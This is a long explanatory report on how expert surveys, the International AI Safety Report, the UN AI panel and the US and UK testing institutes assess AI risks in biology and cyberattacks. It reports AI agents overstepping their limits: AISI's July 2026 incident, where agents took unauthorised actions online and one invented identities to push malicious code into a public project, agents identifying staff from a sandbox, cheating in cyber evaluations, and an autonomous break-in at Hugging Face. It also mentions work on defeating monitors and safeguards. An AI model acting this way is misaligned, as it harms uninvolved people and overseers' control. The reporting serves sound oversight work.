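The virologists made the least accurate predictions even though they knew the most about the work, perhaps because experts forget how hard a task is for a beginner. There were only 17 virologists, so the difference between the groups could also be due to chance.

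Forecasters made opposite mistakes in the two surveys. They expected AI to take years longer than it did to match virologists on a written test, but they overestimated how much it would help novices at the bench. A panel that corrected only for the first mistake might conclude that experts always underestimate AI, and raise its estimate of the danger too far.

Parry and colleagues also used a method close to Cooke's. They scored all participants on 12 questions with known answers and looked separately at the 15 who did best. Those 15 were 10 superforecasters and 5 biosecurity experts, with no virologists. Their median estimate of the chance of a major outbreak was 0.18 per cent, compared with 0.3 per cent for all participants. Skill at predicting a laboratory trial may not carry over to predicting epidemics, so the lower figure is only slightly more credible.

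Three months later, 65 of the forecasters answered again after seeing the trial's results and one another's forecasts. Their median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. Of the 65, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 kept them and 9 raised them. The estimates also moved closer together, but because the forecasters saw the results and the other forecasts at the same time, the survey cannot show how much each contributed to this.

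### How much the numbers can bear

Expert judgement can combine factors that no single test covers. The table of epidemic forecasts takes in AI's abilities, the skill of novices, the behaviour of AI companies and the checks on DNA orders, while a laboratory trial could measure only one of these at a time. The forecasts can also help a government choose between safeguards even if the absolute figures are wrong, as long as the experts have judged the relative effects correctly.

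The absolute figures are very hard to check because large human-caused epidemics are rare. If the annual risk is 0.3 per cent, the chance of ten years without one is 97 per cent. If the risk is five times higher, the chance is still 86 per cent. A decade without such an epidemic would therefore be weak evidence for the lower estimate.

A median also looks more precise than it is. In the second survey's first round, a quarter of forecasters put the risk at 0.005 per cent or less and another quarter at 1 per cent or more. Those figures differ by a factor of 200, so a change in the median from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent is small compared with the disagreement among forecasters.

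Adding more experts helps less if they have all read the same papers and attended the same workshops. The formula *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) estimates how many independent opinions a group is worth, where *n* is the number of people and *r* is the correlation between their errors. By this formula, 46 experts are worth about eight independent ones if the correlation is 0.1, and about two if it is 0.5. Nobody has measured the correlation for this group, but it is unlikely to be zero because the institute recruited partly from major AI-biosecurity workshops and biosecurity think tanks.

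Assessments also go out of date while experts are still writing them. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation cites a 2002 report on bioterrorism whose expert panel expected some key biotechnologies to be three to four years away. When working scientists reviewed the report, the panel learned that some of these technologies already existed.

A fixed schedule of reviews would not have caught that, or the early arrival of AI that could match the virologists. The if-then approach suggests it would be better for the organisers to name in advance the results that would make an estimate obsolete, and to ask the experts again as soon as one occurs.

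## International panels that summarise the evidence

Two international panels now summarise AI research for governments. The *International AI Safety Report* covers the risks of the most capable general-purpose models, and the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI covers almost everything about AI except its military use. Members of both panels read what developers, universities and testing institutes have published and judge how far it can be trusted, but the panels don't test models themselves. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs the first panel and co-chairs the second.

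### Who commissioned the AI Safety Report

The UK government commissioned the Report at its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, with the support of 28 countries and the EU. The UK set the procedures on its own and gave the chair full editorial control, according to *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024), which grew out of a Carnegie Endowment and Oxford University workshop. The first mandate lasted only a year.

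An interim version of the *International AI Safety Report* came out in May 2024. The first full edition, by 96 experts, followed on 29 January 2025, and a shorter "Key Update" on new capabilities came out that October. AAP's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* covers another update, on technical safeguards. The second full edition, from Bengio and colleagues, came out on 3 February 2026 and has 220 pages and 1,451 references. It is narrower than the first, leaving out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, partly to complement the UN panel.

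Governments have a limited role. Twenty-nine countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD (a group of mostly wealthy countries) each nominated one member of an advisory panel that comments on drafts but does not approve the text. Australia, for example, nominated Liming Zhu, a research director at its national science agency.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) list a member nominated by China but none nominated by the United States, the government with the most power over Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. These companies, which build many of the leading models, all reviewed the draft and so could comment on a text about their own products.

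### From published studies to a finding

The 2026 edition uses evidence published before December 2025. Much of the newest AI research never goes through peer review, so the writers also accept company reports and unreviewed papers. They cannot use classified or proprietary data, as Pouget and colleagues pointed out. A company that finds something alarming in a private test can keep it out of the Report by not publishing it.

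A team of more than 30 people writes the chapters, and outside specialists read the early drafts. A combined draft then goes to the advisory panel, to a group of senior researchers, and to reviewers from companies and civil society. The writers decide which comments to accept, and Bengio has final responsibility.

When experts disagree, the writers usually describe both positions and explain what evidence is missing. Advisory panel members could also record a dissent. Ireland's representative did so in the interim version, objecting that its general tone was "excessively negative".

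The writers use ordinary words to say how confident they are. They judged AI "very likely" to have contributed to a rise in phishing because the task is clearly within AI's abilities and several sources describe attackers using it. For influence operations, they wrote "likely" and cited only sources describing its use. The reasons are useful, but one reader might take "likely" to mean 55 per cent and another 85.

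Condensing a long chapter can also change a claim. According to the executive summary, an AI agent found 77 per cent of the vulnerabilities "present in real software". In the chapter on cyberattacks, the figure refers to flaws that a competition's organisers had planted. Nobody knows how many flaws a real program contains, so nobody could calculate what share an agent had found.

### What the 2026 edition found

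Bengio and colleagues found that the best models matched or beat experts on many tests of knowledge relevant to biological weapons. The evidence on uplift was mixed. An Anthropic study found that models without safeguards helped people with stand-in tasks substantially more than internet access alone did. Earlier studies had found small effects or none, but they used older models and had few participants, who may not have been representative.

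A panel is well placed to examine why tests produce different results, because it can compare several of them. But it cannot run the study that would settle how much AI helps with real weapons work, because the law limits such testing. Researchers instead use harmless procedures, such as making a medicine or growing low-risk bacteria, and the panel has to judge how well success at those tasks carries over to weapons work. Most of the available studies concern biology, so the panel's conclusions about chemical weapons have less support.

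Bengio and colleagues had firmer evidence on cyberattacks. They found strong evidence that criminals and state-sponsored groups were using AI, particularly to find flaws and write malicious code. They could not say whether AI had made attacks more frequent or severe overall, because better detection might also explain the increase. Performance was uneven, with one system placing in the top 3 per cent of a hacking contest for high-school students but failing every challenge in a professional one.

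### The UN panel

The UN General Assembly established its panel through resolution 79/325 on 26 August 2025. In February 2026 the Assembly appointed 40 members to the panel by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026). Russia, China and the United States' European allies voted in favour.

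The Assembly chose the members for their expertise, balancing gender and region. They come from 37 countries, with two each from China, Germany and the United States. They serve three-year terms as individuals and have promised not to take instructions from any government. Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist, is the other co-chair.

The resolution limits the United Nations panel to "the non-military domain", which the panel concluded also excludes the misuse of chemistry and biology where it concerns the military. Its members may therefore ask whether a model would help a terrorist group make a toxin, but not whether it would help a state's weapons programme. The panel must also not prescribe policy. Unlike the EU's scientific panel on AI, which can send alerts to regulators, it has no formal way to make an authority respond to a finding.

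By late November 2026 the panel had published a preliminary report and at least two thematic briefs. The preliminary report came out on 1 July, and the first comprehensive one is due in 2027, according to the United Nations (2026). The first brief, published in September, was about AI agents that had broken into another company's systems. The UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* describes the second, which is mainly about how countries can benefit from AI. The second brief also found that people can get around a model's safeguards more easily in some languages that have little training data, so a safeguard that works in English may fail in another language.

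The panel wrote its preliminary report in about three months, with one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. The text represents a "broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point. It covers seven fields, from child safety to economics, so dual-use capabilities get little space. Claude Mythos Preview prompted the main passage on them, a two-page box about hacking.

The panel's haste shows in places. It describes a "1,000% surge" in the security flaws that Mozilla fixed each month in Firefox, but its own figures, a rise from between 20 and 30 to 423, imply an increase of at least 1,300 per cent. It also writes that studies show AI steadily lowering the expertise needed to develop and use engineered biological agents, but cites none of them in that passage. The mixed results on uplift do not support such a firm statement, although the panel adds that the extent of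 the risk is poorly understood.

### The climate panel's approval and its vocabulary

Many proposals for an AI panel take the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) as their model. Scientists write its long reports, and representatives of 195 governments then approve a summary for policymakers line by line.

| | AI Safety Report | UN panel on AI | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Risks of advanced general-purpose AI | Benefits and risks of AI, except military uses | Climate change |
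| Final say over the text | The chair and writers | The 40 members | Scientists for the full report, governments for the summary |
| Main sources | Published research, including work without peer review | Published research, including work without peer review | Mostly peer-reviewed research |
| Time between full reports | About a year | A year, as planned | Five to seven years |
| Confidence | Ordinary words | Ordinary words | Fixed scales |

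Government approval gives the findings political weight. A government that has publicly accepted a sentence will find it awkward to call it alarmist a year later, and negotiators can use the sentence without debating the science again. Pouget and colleagues also value the process itself, because officials from rival states have to work through the evidence together.

This process is slow and sometimes makes the findings less clear. A five-year cycle ending in February 2026 would have begun almost two years before ChatGPT came out. Most of that time goes on planning, drafting and review. The approval meeting lasts only a week or two, so an AI panel could in theory ask governments to approve a few pages every year. But governments would then bargain over statements about their own companies. Critics have accused the IPCC of making its predictions too optimistic for the sake of compromise, and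 bargaining could be harder on a UN panel whose creation the United States opposed.

The IPCC's fixed vocabulary would be easier to adopt. Its scientists rate the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement between studies as low, medium or high. They combine these ratings into a level of confidence, from "very low" to "very high". Where they can estimate a probability, they use "likely" for at least 66 per cent, "very likely" for at least 90 per cent and "virtually certain" for at least 99 per cent.

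On the confidence scale, the claim that AI can find flaws in software would probably receive a high rating, because competitions, benchmarks and real discoveries all support it. The claim that AI has made cyberattacks more severe would receive a low one. The probability words would be harder to apply because they need a clearly defined outcome and a date, which a claim such as "AI will help novices make weapons" lacks. A fixed vocabulary would let readers see whether the experts had become more confident from one edition to the next, though it would not correct weak evidence.

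### How long one finding lasted

In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI systems were automating more parts of cyberattacks but "cannot yet execute them autonomously". They concluded this because nobody had reported a fully autonomous attack in the real world, and because AI agents in research settings lost track of their progress and failed to recover from simple errors.

This was a fair reading of the evidence at the time. In the most advanced case they described, which an AI developer reported in November 2025, a model did 80 to 90 per cent of the work of an intrusion and people made the critical decisions.

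The finding was out of date within six months. Between May and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models, according to Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026). In September, Bengio told the Security Council that agents had "autonomously launched coordinated cyberattacks" (*Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*).

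The agents were under evaluation at the company that built them, so the incident does not show that a criminal could have done the same with a public model. The UN panel's immediate lesson was that people had neglected basic cybersecurity, so a better-defended target might have withstood the attack. Even so, it was no longer accurate to say that AI agents cannot carry out such an attack.

Test scores also rose. CyberGym tests whether AI agents can reproduce 1,507 known flaws in real software. The United Nations panel puts the best score in mid-2025 at 22.6 per cent. The generation of models before Mythos, probably those available when the Report came out, reached 66.6 per cent, and the newest preview models reached 83.1 per cent.

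A more careful statement, such as "Nobody had reported a fully autonomous attack before December 2025", would still be true. The word "cannot" presented a lack of reports and some laboratory failures as a limit on the technology. The yearly schedule adds to the problem, because if the next edition comes out in February 2027, governments will by then be relying on evidence at least fourteen months old, unless an interim update replaces it.

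The UN panel responded faster, publishing its brief on the break-in on 21 September, about two months after the incident ended. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) separates what the incident showed from what more capable agents might do later, and it does not predict a severe loss of control.

### One process or two

In 2024, before the UN panel existed, Pouget and colleagues argued that no single body could be fast, scientifically deep and acceptable to every government. They expected the UN to be slow. They thought poorer countries, and powers such as China and France, might lose interest in a report that covered only the dangers of advanced AI, but a report broad enough to satisfy them would take longer and give governments more to disagree about.

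They therefore proposed two processes. In the first, the UN would follow the IPCC's model, with governments helping to write broad reports over several years. In the second, independent scientists would produce a narrow report on advanced AI at least once a year, with a permanent host such as the OECD or the International Science Council, a federation of scientific bodies. The UN could draw on the narrow report without waiting for it or agreeing with it.

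The UN did not follow this plan. Its panel is broad, but scientists and other experts control the text and publish every year. There are now two expert-led panels and none in which governments approve the findings, which weakens the case for having both. The panels also share people. Besides Bengio, the computer scientists Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf sit on the UN panel and served as senior advisers to the Report. The UN panel cites the Report repeatedly, so a minister should not treat agreement between them as two independent opinions.

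Having Bengio head both panels carries another risk. Two days after the brief on the break-in, he urged the Security Council to act, calling uncontrolled AI an "unprecedented threat". Neither panel's text recommends a policy, but a government that dislikes their findings can now dismiss both by pointing to his advocacy.

A single panel would save money and experts' time and stop governments from quoting whichever report suited them. Pouget and colleagues accepted that if only one process were possible, the UN's would probably be the most viable. However, a merger on the UN's present terms would considerably reduce coverage of dual-use capabilities. The Report has full chapters on cyberattacks and on biological and chemical risks, and it covers attackers who work for states. The UN panel would have to leave out any of this work that counted as military.

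## How government institutes test AI models

The international panels depend on other people's test results. Many of the results on dangerous capabilities come from two government institutes, CAISI in the United States and AISI in the United Kingdom. Unless a model's weights are public, the institutes need its developer's cooperation to test it before release.

### Two institutes of unequal size

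CAISI began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. It signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024 and renegotiated them after the commerce secretary gave it a new name and mandate in 2025. A spokesperson said in May 2026 that both partnerships were continuing, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

On 5 May 2026, CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, including some on unreleased models. The agreements allow testing in classified settings, and evaluators from other parts of the government may take part.

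CAISI does this work on $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story. That would put the British institute's budget at roughly $80 million. CAISI has also lacked steady leadership. The government hired a director in April 2026 and fired them within days. The next director resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in.

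The UK's AISI started in late 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. By May 2024, when it announced an office in San Francisco, its technical team had more than 30 researchers. *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year* lists the subjects of its first tests: cyberattacks, chemical and biological misuse, autonomous agents, safeguards and effects on society. The institute has since studied how well AI models persuade people and how well companies can supervise their own models.

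By the end of 2025, UK AISI was working with Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere. The last three had signed broader agreements with the British government that included a commitment to work with the institute. In May 2026, Microsoft joined them on the same day it signed with CAISI.

### From an agreement to a result

Once an institute has access, it has to choose which models to test. UK AISI said in 2024 that it focused on models likely to match or surpass the best existing ones in general ability. It also tests some open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

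CAISI's mandate determines which subjects it tests, while AISI has had more freedom to set its own agenda. Testers also need a suitable version of the model, because the public version may refuse to help with an attack that it is capable of carrying out. Developers therefore frequently give CAISI versions with reduced or removed safeguards. AISI can switch off some developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that detect and block dangerous requests.

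A developer's own safety tests often measure a model's behavior rather than its capabilities. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) defines a safety evaluation as a test of whether a model does the right thing with a given request, and distinguishes this from measuring specific capabilities. A model could do very well on such a test and still have a dangerous ability that appears once someone removes the safeguards. AISI also tests the safeguards. In February 2026 it announced an automated method that had found general ways around the best-defended systems, and in July it described its attempts to defeat the monitors that AI companies use internally.

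AISI tests cyber capability in two main ways. Narrow tasks measure single skills at four levels of difficulty. Cyber ranges are simulated networks in which a model must plan and carry out a long, multi-step attack. AISI at first adapted public hacking puzzles, but Mahmoud Ghanem, who works on the ranges, considered these too simple and unrealistic. They also showed little about how a model would cope with defenders watching the network (Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*). The institute therefore began to build its own ranges, with several operating systems and defensive software.

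The institute then tells the developer what it found. According to NIST's description of the CAISI agreements, this feedback is meant to lead to "voluntary product improvements", so the developer decides whether to change anything. The British government says that companies use AISI's findings to strengthen their safeguards (*AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*). Finally, the institute publishes the results or keeps them private, and CAISI's and AISI's practices on this have diverged.

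### One model, tested in a week

In July 2026 the two institutes tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot released the model on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. The institutes published their results on 23 July in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

ExploitBench, one of the tests, gives a model a known software flaw and measures whether it can develop a working attack. Kimi K3 achieved a full exploit in none of the 41 tasks, while leading US models did so in 20, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports an overall score of 32.2 per cent for Kimi K3 and an average of 76.2 per cent for the top US models, which it does not identify.

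The other was a cyber range called "The Last Ones", a simulated company network with a 32-step path from the first foothold to the target. The evaluators gave Kimi K3 initial access, and it completed the path in one of ten attempts (TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*). The network was deliberately vulnerable and had no active defenders. The institutes concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended business networks on its own if someone directed it to and gave it initial access.

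The headlines on these two articles are both accurate but give opposite impressions. The gap in scores helps a reader judge which country leads, but the one successful attempt matters more to someone who runs a small company's network, because anyone would soon be able to download the model.

The timing gave network owners four days' notice but gave the institutes no power over Moonshot, which later published the weights under its own licence.

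### AISI's latest results

UK AISI measures how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones, which developers keep on their own servers. Governments can use this gap to estimate how long they have before a capability becomes available without the developer's protections. A July 2026 entry in *Updates on AISI's work* reports that two open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025.

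A newer result roughly fits that estimate. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and published its weights in November. UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that it did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, which dates from June, on three new cyber ranges with stronger defences. Kimi K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to reach that level, though neither model completed AISI's hardest range.

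The gap has stayed about the same, while the models people can download have become much more capable. In July, Kimi K3 finished one deliberately vulnerable network in a tenth of its attempts. Its successor now matches a model that AISI thought powerful enough to keep from most of its own staff during an emergency that same month.

AISI has published much less in 2026 about chemistry and biology, perhaps partly because the results are more sensitive. Two studies came out on 26 October. In the first, AISI examined whether filtering dangerous data out of the training of open-weight protein models makes them safer. The filtering worked and left the models' other abilities largely intact, but further training on new data might undo its effect.

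The second study tested whether AI coding agents can rebuild a published biological tool from limited information, such as the paper that describes it. Some developers give such tools only to approved users, but this offers less protection if an outsider can have an agent rebuild the tool. Neither study measures how much a chatbot would help a novice in a laboratory, the question on which the experts and forecasters disagreed.

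### What CAISI still publishes

In June 2026 administration officials told CAISI to pause public reports on its reviews of AI models while agencies carried out the president's new executive order. The Wall Street Journal reported this from unnamed sources, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Despite the pause, the joint assessment of Kimi K3 appeared on NIST's website in July. In August members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped, and on 8 November ABC News still said the institute had stopped publishing its research.

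Before the pause, CAISI published evaluations of several Chinese models. It found, for example, that Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, was the most capable Chinese model at the time but lagged behind the leading American ones. In late 2024, CAISI's predecessor and AISI also published joint evaluations of two American models, Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

Since then the British institute has been the better public source on American models. In spring 2026 it published cyber evaluations of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of the institute's simulated attacks from start to finish. CAISI may well have tested the same models, but the only government evaluations of them available to the public are British.

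Institutes have good reasons to keep some results secret. A detailed report on a model's hacking ability could show criminals where to begin, and developers might share less if they expected it to become public. Neither reason explains why CAISI could not publish a score and a short summary, as AISI does. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, the White House has also kept private the voluntary testing framework it completed in August.

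Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials could alter or tone down findings to please the industry, though the story gives no example. Others think a closer link with the president could bring the institute more attention and money. Without published results, outsiders would have trouble telling which had happened.

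### The incident of July 2026

UK AISI's *Incident Report* (August 2026) describes a cyber test in which AI agents acted against real people and organisations. The institute was comparing two cyber ranges by running seven models on them, 122 times in all. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet. AISI's security staff found this out after noticing, on 28 July 2026, that data was leaving a test system through a network that hides where internet traffic comes from.

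Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code accepted into a public software project and invented identities to press for its approval, but the project's maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on people being vigilant.

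AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. They had not broken out of their test system to get online. AISI had also turned off the developers' cyber filters and had not told the agents what they must not do online. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the task appear impossible to solve without going beyond the test. In others, the agent had the right instructions and still went beyond the test.

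The institute's more serious mistake was to rely on a judgement it had made with earlier models, that open internet access was an acceptable risk. It acknowledged that it had not reconsidered this quickly enough as models improved. There had been warning signs. In April, AISI reported that an agent in one of its sandboxes (sealed-off test environments) had worked out the institute's name and a staff member's identity. On 21 July, a week before the discovery, it reported finding cheating in all its cyber evaluations.

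The unauthorised actions began on 25 July, and general security monitoring took three days to detect them because nobody had set up live monitoring of the test. Once alerted, staff stopped every run within about an hour and disabled internal access to the most capable models.

AISI then paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. It committed itself to three changes before resuming them, and reported in UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had made all three:

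- Staff must now justify giving an agent internet access, and the cyber ranges have tighter controls on what it can reach.
- Monitoring follows each evaluation as it runs, so that staff can catch or block actions outside the task.
- The design of a test must assume that a capable model may exceed its task, and staff check that the intended solution works.

On 1 October AISI announced that it could resume most of its evaluations, with more security work still to come. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre had helped with the changes.

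The first change extends the tight network controls that AISI already used in its other evaluations. But if an agent can no longer reach tools that a real attacker would have, its score may understate what it could do outside the test. AISI hopes to keep the tests realistic while limiting the danger, perhaps by letting agents reach only the tools they need.

AISI itself found the problem, decided what had caused it and judged the repairs. It did publish a 35-page technical report, as the law firm Pinsent Masons noted. It also planned an independent review by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, but was still working out the scope when it disclosed the incident. The review would be most useful if METR could see the raw records of all 122 runs, including those AISI judged harmless.

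The maintainer who rejected the code had never agreed to take part in a test. An institute that runs powerful agents with their safeguards off puts strangers at some risk, much as a laboratory that works on dangerous viruses does. In the United States, such a laboratory has to show a committee how it will manage that risk before it receives federal money. No such committee oversees AISI, which might have planned internet access differently if it had needed approval from someone outside the project.

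### What the testers depend on

AISI gets access to advanced models through voluntary agreements, according to Country News' *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new breaches*, as does CAISI. A company that dislikes how an institute treats it can therefore decline to renew. No public evidence shows that the risk of losing access has changed a finding, but managers must know that an institute would lose much of its reason to exist if a major developer withdrew.

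The British agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere are part of wider partnerships between the companies and the government, which also wants AI to help the economy. So a minister might find an alarming report on a partner's product inconvenient.

The institutes also have little time for testing. They published what they called a preliminary report on Kimi K3 a week after its release, and they tried the simulated network only ten times. The institutes, not Moonshot, set that deadline by choosing to report before the weights came out. When a model is unreleased, the developer's launch date limits testing time in a similar way. Hurried testing tends to make a model look weaker, because agents can solve harder tasks when evaluators let them use more computing power, as AISI found in 2026.

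Testers may also lack information that the company has. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, explains that some methods require much more access than an ordinary user gets. For instance, if a developer plans to publish a model's weights, evaluators should be able to train it further, because people who want to misuse it will be able to do that. CAISI says developers "frequently" give it models without full safeguards, which implies that they do not always do so.

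Many people with the skills to test AI models have worked for the companies that build them. In its first months, AISI recruited leaders from DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Like the company experts in the OPCW's working group, recruits from AI companies bring inside knowledge, but they may have friends, shares or future jobs at the company whose model they are judging. The institutes could partly address these conflicts of interest by publishing staff interests and keeping people who recently left a company out of decisions about it.

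### A repair that followed from testing

The clearest public case of a test leading to a change is a security fix to ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses a computer on a user's behalf. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two previously unknown flaws in the product. An attacker who combined them with a way of misleading the AI could have taken control of a user's session, and CAISI's demonstration of this attack worked about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day.

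Outsiders can verify only part of this. AISI published its own account that same month of its voluntary work with OpenAI and Anthropic on model security, which confirms that they collaborated. Most details of the repair come from OpenAI, which had an interest in showing how quickly it had acted. Others can no longer repeat the attack because OpenAI has changed the product, and nobody can know whether OpenAI's own staff would have found the flaws a week later.

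Researchers often publish the technical details of a software flaw after the company has repaired it, which lets others check both the flaw and the repair. In 2025 AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre explored how to adapt that practice to AI safeguards.

The change was also easy for OpenAI to accept, because a security flaw threatens the company's own customers and this one took a day to fix. A finding that a model could help someone make a weapon might call for a delay of weeks while competitors caught up, so OpenAI's quick response is weak evidence of how a company would act on such a finding.

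### Who should write the tests

Whoever writes a test decides what counts as dangerous, how hard the tasks are and how much help the model gets. Anthropic acknowledges that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it". Thurnherr and colleagues compare four ways of assigning the job of writing tests.

| Who writes the test | Main advantages | Main drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| A government institute | Independence from the companies; access to secret information | Expensive; does little to help other test-writers develop |
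| An institute with hired experts | Specialist knowledge; the government can still oversee the work | Expensive; takes time to coordinate |
| An independent group with a grant | Flexible; several groups can check each other's results | Harder for the public to oversee |
| The AI company | Great expertise and full access to the model; cheap for the government | A reason to write tests that its models pass |

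Thurnherr and colleagues would first ask who is able to write a given test, and then which of them is most suitable. Their nine criteria include the need for secret information, how soon the harm could occur and how much access to the model the work requires. They would give public bodies a larger role where the danger is serious and everyone else has a financial reason to be lenient.

By these criteria, who should write a test depends on the hazard. A test based on how real chemical weapons programmes worked might need classified records, so a government should write it. Much biological testing does not need them, because a test can measure how well a model helps with ordinary laboratory problems. An independent group can write that kind of test, as SecureBio helped to do for the comparison with virologists. If models are suddenly finding dangerous flaws in common software, it may be better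 to accept a company's test this month than to wait a year for the government's.

Some independent testing groups rely on AI companies for their income, and may hesitate to fail a customer's model if they need another contract. Grants from governments or foundations reduce that pressure, as would a rule that lets someone other than the company choose the tester.

Governments can also share testing tools and methods instead of each building their own. AISI released its testing software, Inspect, in April 2024 so that companies, universities and other governments could run tests in the same format. AISI also belongs to a network of institutes from nine countries and the European Union, which completed its first guidance on good evaluation practice in July 2026 (UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026)). Shared methods make results easier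 to compare, but if every institute copies the same flawed test, their agreement will be little evidence that the results are correct.

An institute that publishes its test questions risks models being trained on them, but outsiders can't judge the quality of questions that stay private. One compromise would be to let a second institute or an independent group inspect the private test, rerun it on the same model, and publish whether it got the same result. AISI and CAISI are well placed to do this for each other, provided that CAISI is allowed to publish its findings.

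## What a capability test shows about risk

Evaluators measure how well a model, or a person using one, performs tasks that they have chosen, and then have to judge how those tasks relate to real harm. Even if CAISI and AISI tested the same model separately and got the same score, nobody could infer the risk of an attack from that score. Some kinds of test reflect real harm much more closely than others, but the ones that do so best take the longest and are done least often.

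### Choosing what to test

Nobody can test everything a general-purpose model does, so evaluators start from the harms they want to prevent. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, divides biological risks into two groups in *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026). AI may lower the barriers to entry, so that people with little training can use advanced methods. It may also raise the ceiling of harm by helping skilled people make something worse than they could alone. A trial with beginners can show whether AI lowers the barriers, but it gives almost no information about whether it raises the ceiling.

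Specialised models that work with genetic or protein sequences could particularly affect the ceiling. In 2025 Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues published a list for evaluators of such models, *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*. The group's earlier paper, *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), argues that evaluators should prioritise capabilities that would substantially simplify, speed up or enable work that could cause a new pandemic, a comparable outbreak in animals or plants, or widespread environmental damage. This rule applies whatever the user's intent, so it also covers laboratory accidents.

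Pannu and colleagues started with the obstacles recorded in the National Academies' 2018 study of synthetic biology and looked for developments in AI that might reduce each one. These obstacles were holding back the capabilities ranked in the study, and included laboratory procedures that often fail and poor knowledge of how genes produce complex traits. Language models could help people troubleshoot a procedure, for example, and specialised models might one day predict complex traits from genes. An evaluator who follows this method can ignore many impressive biological skills because they would not remove an obstacle.

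The group thought "bioweapons planning" was too vague to test for and hard to apply to models that don't write plans. Its own approach depends on someone having already recognised the obstacles, and the 2018 study predates today's models. The approach also gives low priority to attacks that would harm dozens of people instead of millions, so a police force might reasonably want a different list.

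### Four kinds of test

| Method | What goes in | What evaluators score | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question benchmark | A fixed set of questions with known answers | The share of correct answers | Whether a person could ask the right question and act on the answer |
| Expert red-teaming | Specialists who try to get harmful help from the model | The specialists' judgement of that help | What a beginner would get, and what the specialists could do without the model |
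| Agent tasks | A model with tools in a simulated environment | Whether it reaches the goal, or how many steps it completes | Usually live defenders and real equipment |
| Randomised trial | People whom chance assigns to work with or without AI | The difference in success between the groups | Steps too dangerous to include, and people with real intent |

Evaluators can cheaply repeat benchmarks on every new model. One such benchmark is a virology test on which OpenAI's o3 outscored 94 per cent of experts. This result does not establish that AI is "lowering barriers to the development of biological weapons", although a guest article in AI Frontiers, *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025), presented it that way. Experts wrote the questions in technical language, and a beginner may not know enough to ask them or to spot a wrong answer, as Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026)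 point out in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

Red-teamers can ask follow-up questions and pursue a weakness that no fixed test would have covered. But an expert red-teamer supplies part of the skill. A virologist who gets a vague answer knows which detail is missing and asks for it. A panel of experts may therefore rate the model as very helpful when a beginner would have stopped at the vague answer. The model's help also needs to be compared with existing sources, because a textbook might offer the same help.

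Agent tasks test what a model can do with almost no human involvement. Most published agent tasks concern hacking, but *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, reports that agents have beaten the median expert at designing DNA fragments and at laboratory automation tasks. Agents' scores depend heavily on how many attempts evaluators make. Kimi K3 succeeded once in ten attempts on a simulated company network, which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 2 to 40 per cent. If the true rate is 10 per cent, an attacker who can try ten times has a 65 per cent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.9¹⁰). The chance is much lower if the first failure alerts the defenders.

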